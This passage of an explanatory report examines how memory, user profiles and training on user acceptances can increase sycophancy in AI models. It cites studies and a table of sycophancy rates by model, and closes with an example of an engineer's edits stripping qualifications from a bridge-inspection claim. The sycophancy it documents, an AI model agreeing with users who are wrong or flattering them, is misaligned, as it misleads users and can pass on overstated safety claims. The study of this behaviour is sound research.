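Glickman and Sharot traced the network's part in this to noise in its training answers. When they trained it on correct answers, with just enough switched to make 53% "more sad", it reproduced the three-point bias without increasing it. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every set as more sad. If the faces don't help predict the answer, the best guess is always the more common answer. Acceptances from a user who rarely checks are noisy in a similar way, so training on them could turn a slight habit into a fixed rule.

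The network in the experiment learned from 50 people and then worked with others, so the experiment didn't follow one person's loop. The same process can also improve people's judgments when the AI is accurate. In a different task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. A biased algorithm influenced people just as much, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Users may therefore be poor judges of whether an assistant has changed their habits.

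### Assistants that remember the user

An assistant can adapt to someone without being retrained if the software adds notes about them, or their past conversations, to each request. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, then asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts. The conflicts were based on Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

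| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

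The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of their effect. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user, so not all of the increase comes from information about the user.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models with invented users. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long maths and science conversation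 separated the profile from the question, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context.

Both studies tested memory rather than training on acceptances, but memory and training could reinforce each other. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic answers led users to trust, prefer and depend on AI more. If users also accept agreeable answers more often, training on their acceptances would strengthen the sycophancy that their profile has already encouraged.

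### When the user's choice is the standard

Many of the things an assistant learns are matters of preference, so the user can't be wrong about them. Jin and colleagues found that 36% of a sample of ChatGPT users preferred concise answers and 50% preferred long, informative ones. An assistant that learned from all users' pooled feedback would tend to write long answers, which would suit about a third of them badly. These differences aren't errors, so a developer shouldn't want to average them out.

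Learning from individuals seems to work well for such preferences. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a reward that used each user's history had a 61.0% win rate on personalisation, against 52.7% for a reward that treated everyone alike. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers. After 50 interactions, the trained model's answers suited that user better than the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted. Real people may be less consistent than a simulated user, but a developer has good reason to learn someone's preferred tone, layout and working habits from what they accept.

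Agreeing with the user isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, in three collections of human preferences between AI answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often. This tendency was often strongest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in one collection and trailed by 2.3 in another. Some feedback therefore rewards agreement that isn't deserved, though the data don't show that people simply like flattery.

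One way to separate preference from fact is to ask whether the right answer would change if the user changed their mind. It would for the greeting in an email, but not for the day a payment is due. The order of a date can be a matter of preference or affect the facts. "3 April 2026" and "April 3, 2026" mean the same thing, so the lawyer can have whichever looks better. In 03/04/2026, the order determines the date, so the contract has to follow the convention its readers will use. An assistant that always spelled out the month could use the lawyer's preferred order without causing the mistake.

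In other cases, preference and accuracy are harder to separate. Suppose an engineer likes short emails, and the assistant drafts "We found no cracks in the parts of the bridge we could reach." The engineer shortens it to "We found no cracks in the bridge." The edit suits the engineer's preference, but the new sentence claims more than the inspection found. After enough edits like this, the assistant may start to leave out such qualifications itself, and the engineer will probably accept the result.

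The developer could still learn the engineer's preferred length from edits that leave every claim unchanged, such as cutting a greeting. If an edit changes a claim, someone should compare it with the inspection report before the assistant learns from it. A language model could sort the edits first, but it might mistake the loss of a qualification for a change of style, so for safety reports it would be sensible to hold back any edit that might have changed a claim until someone has checked it.
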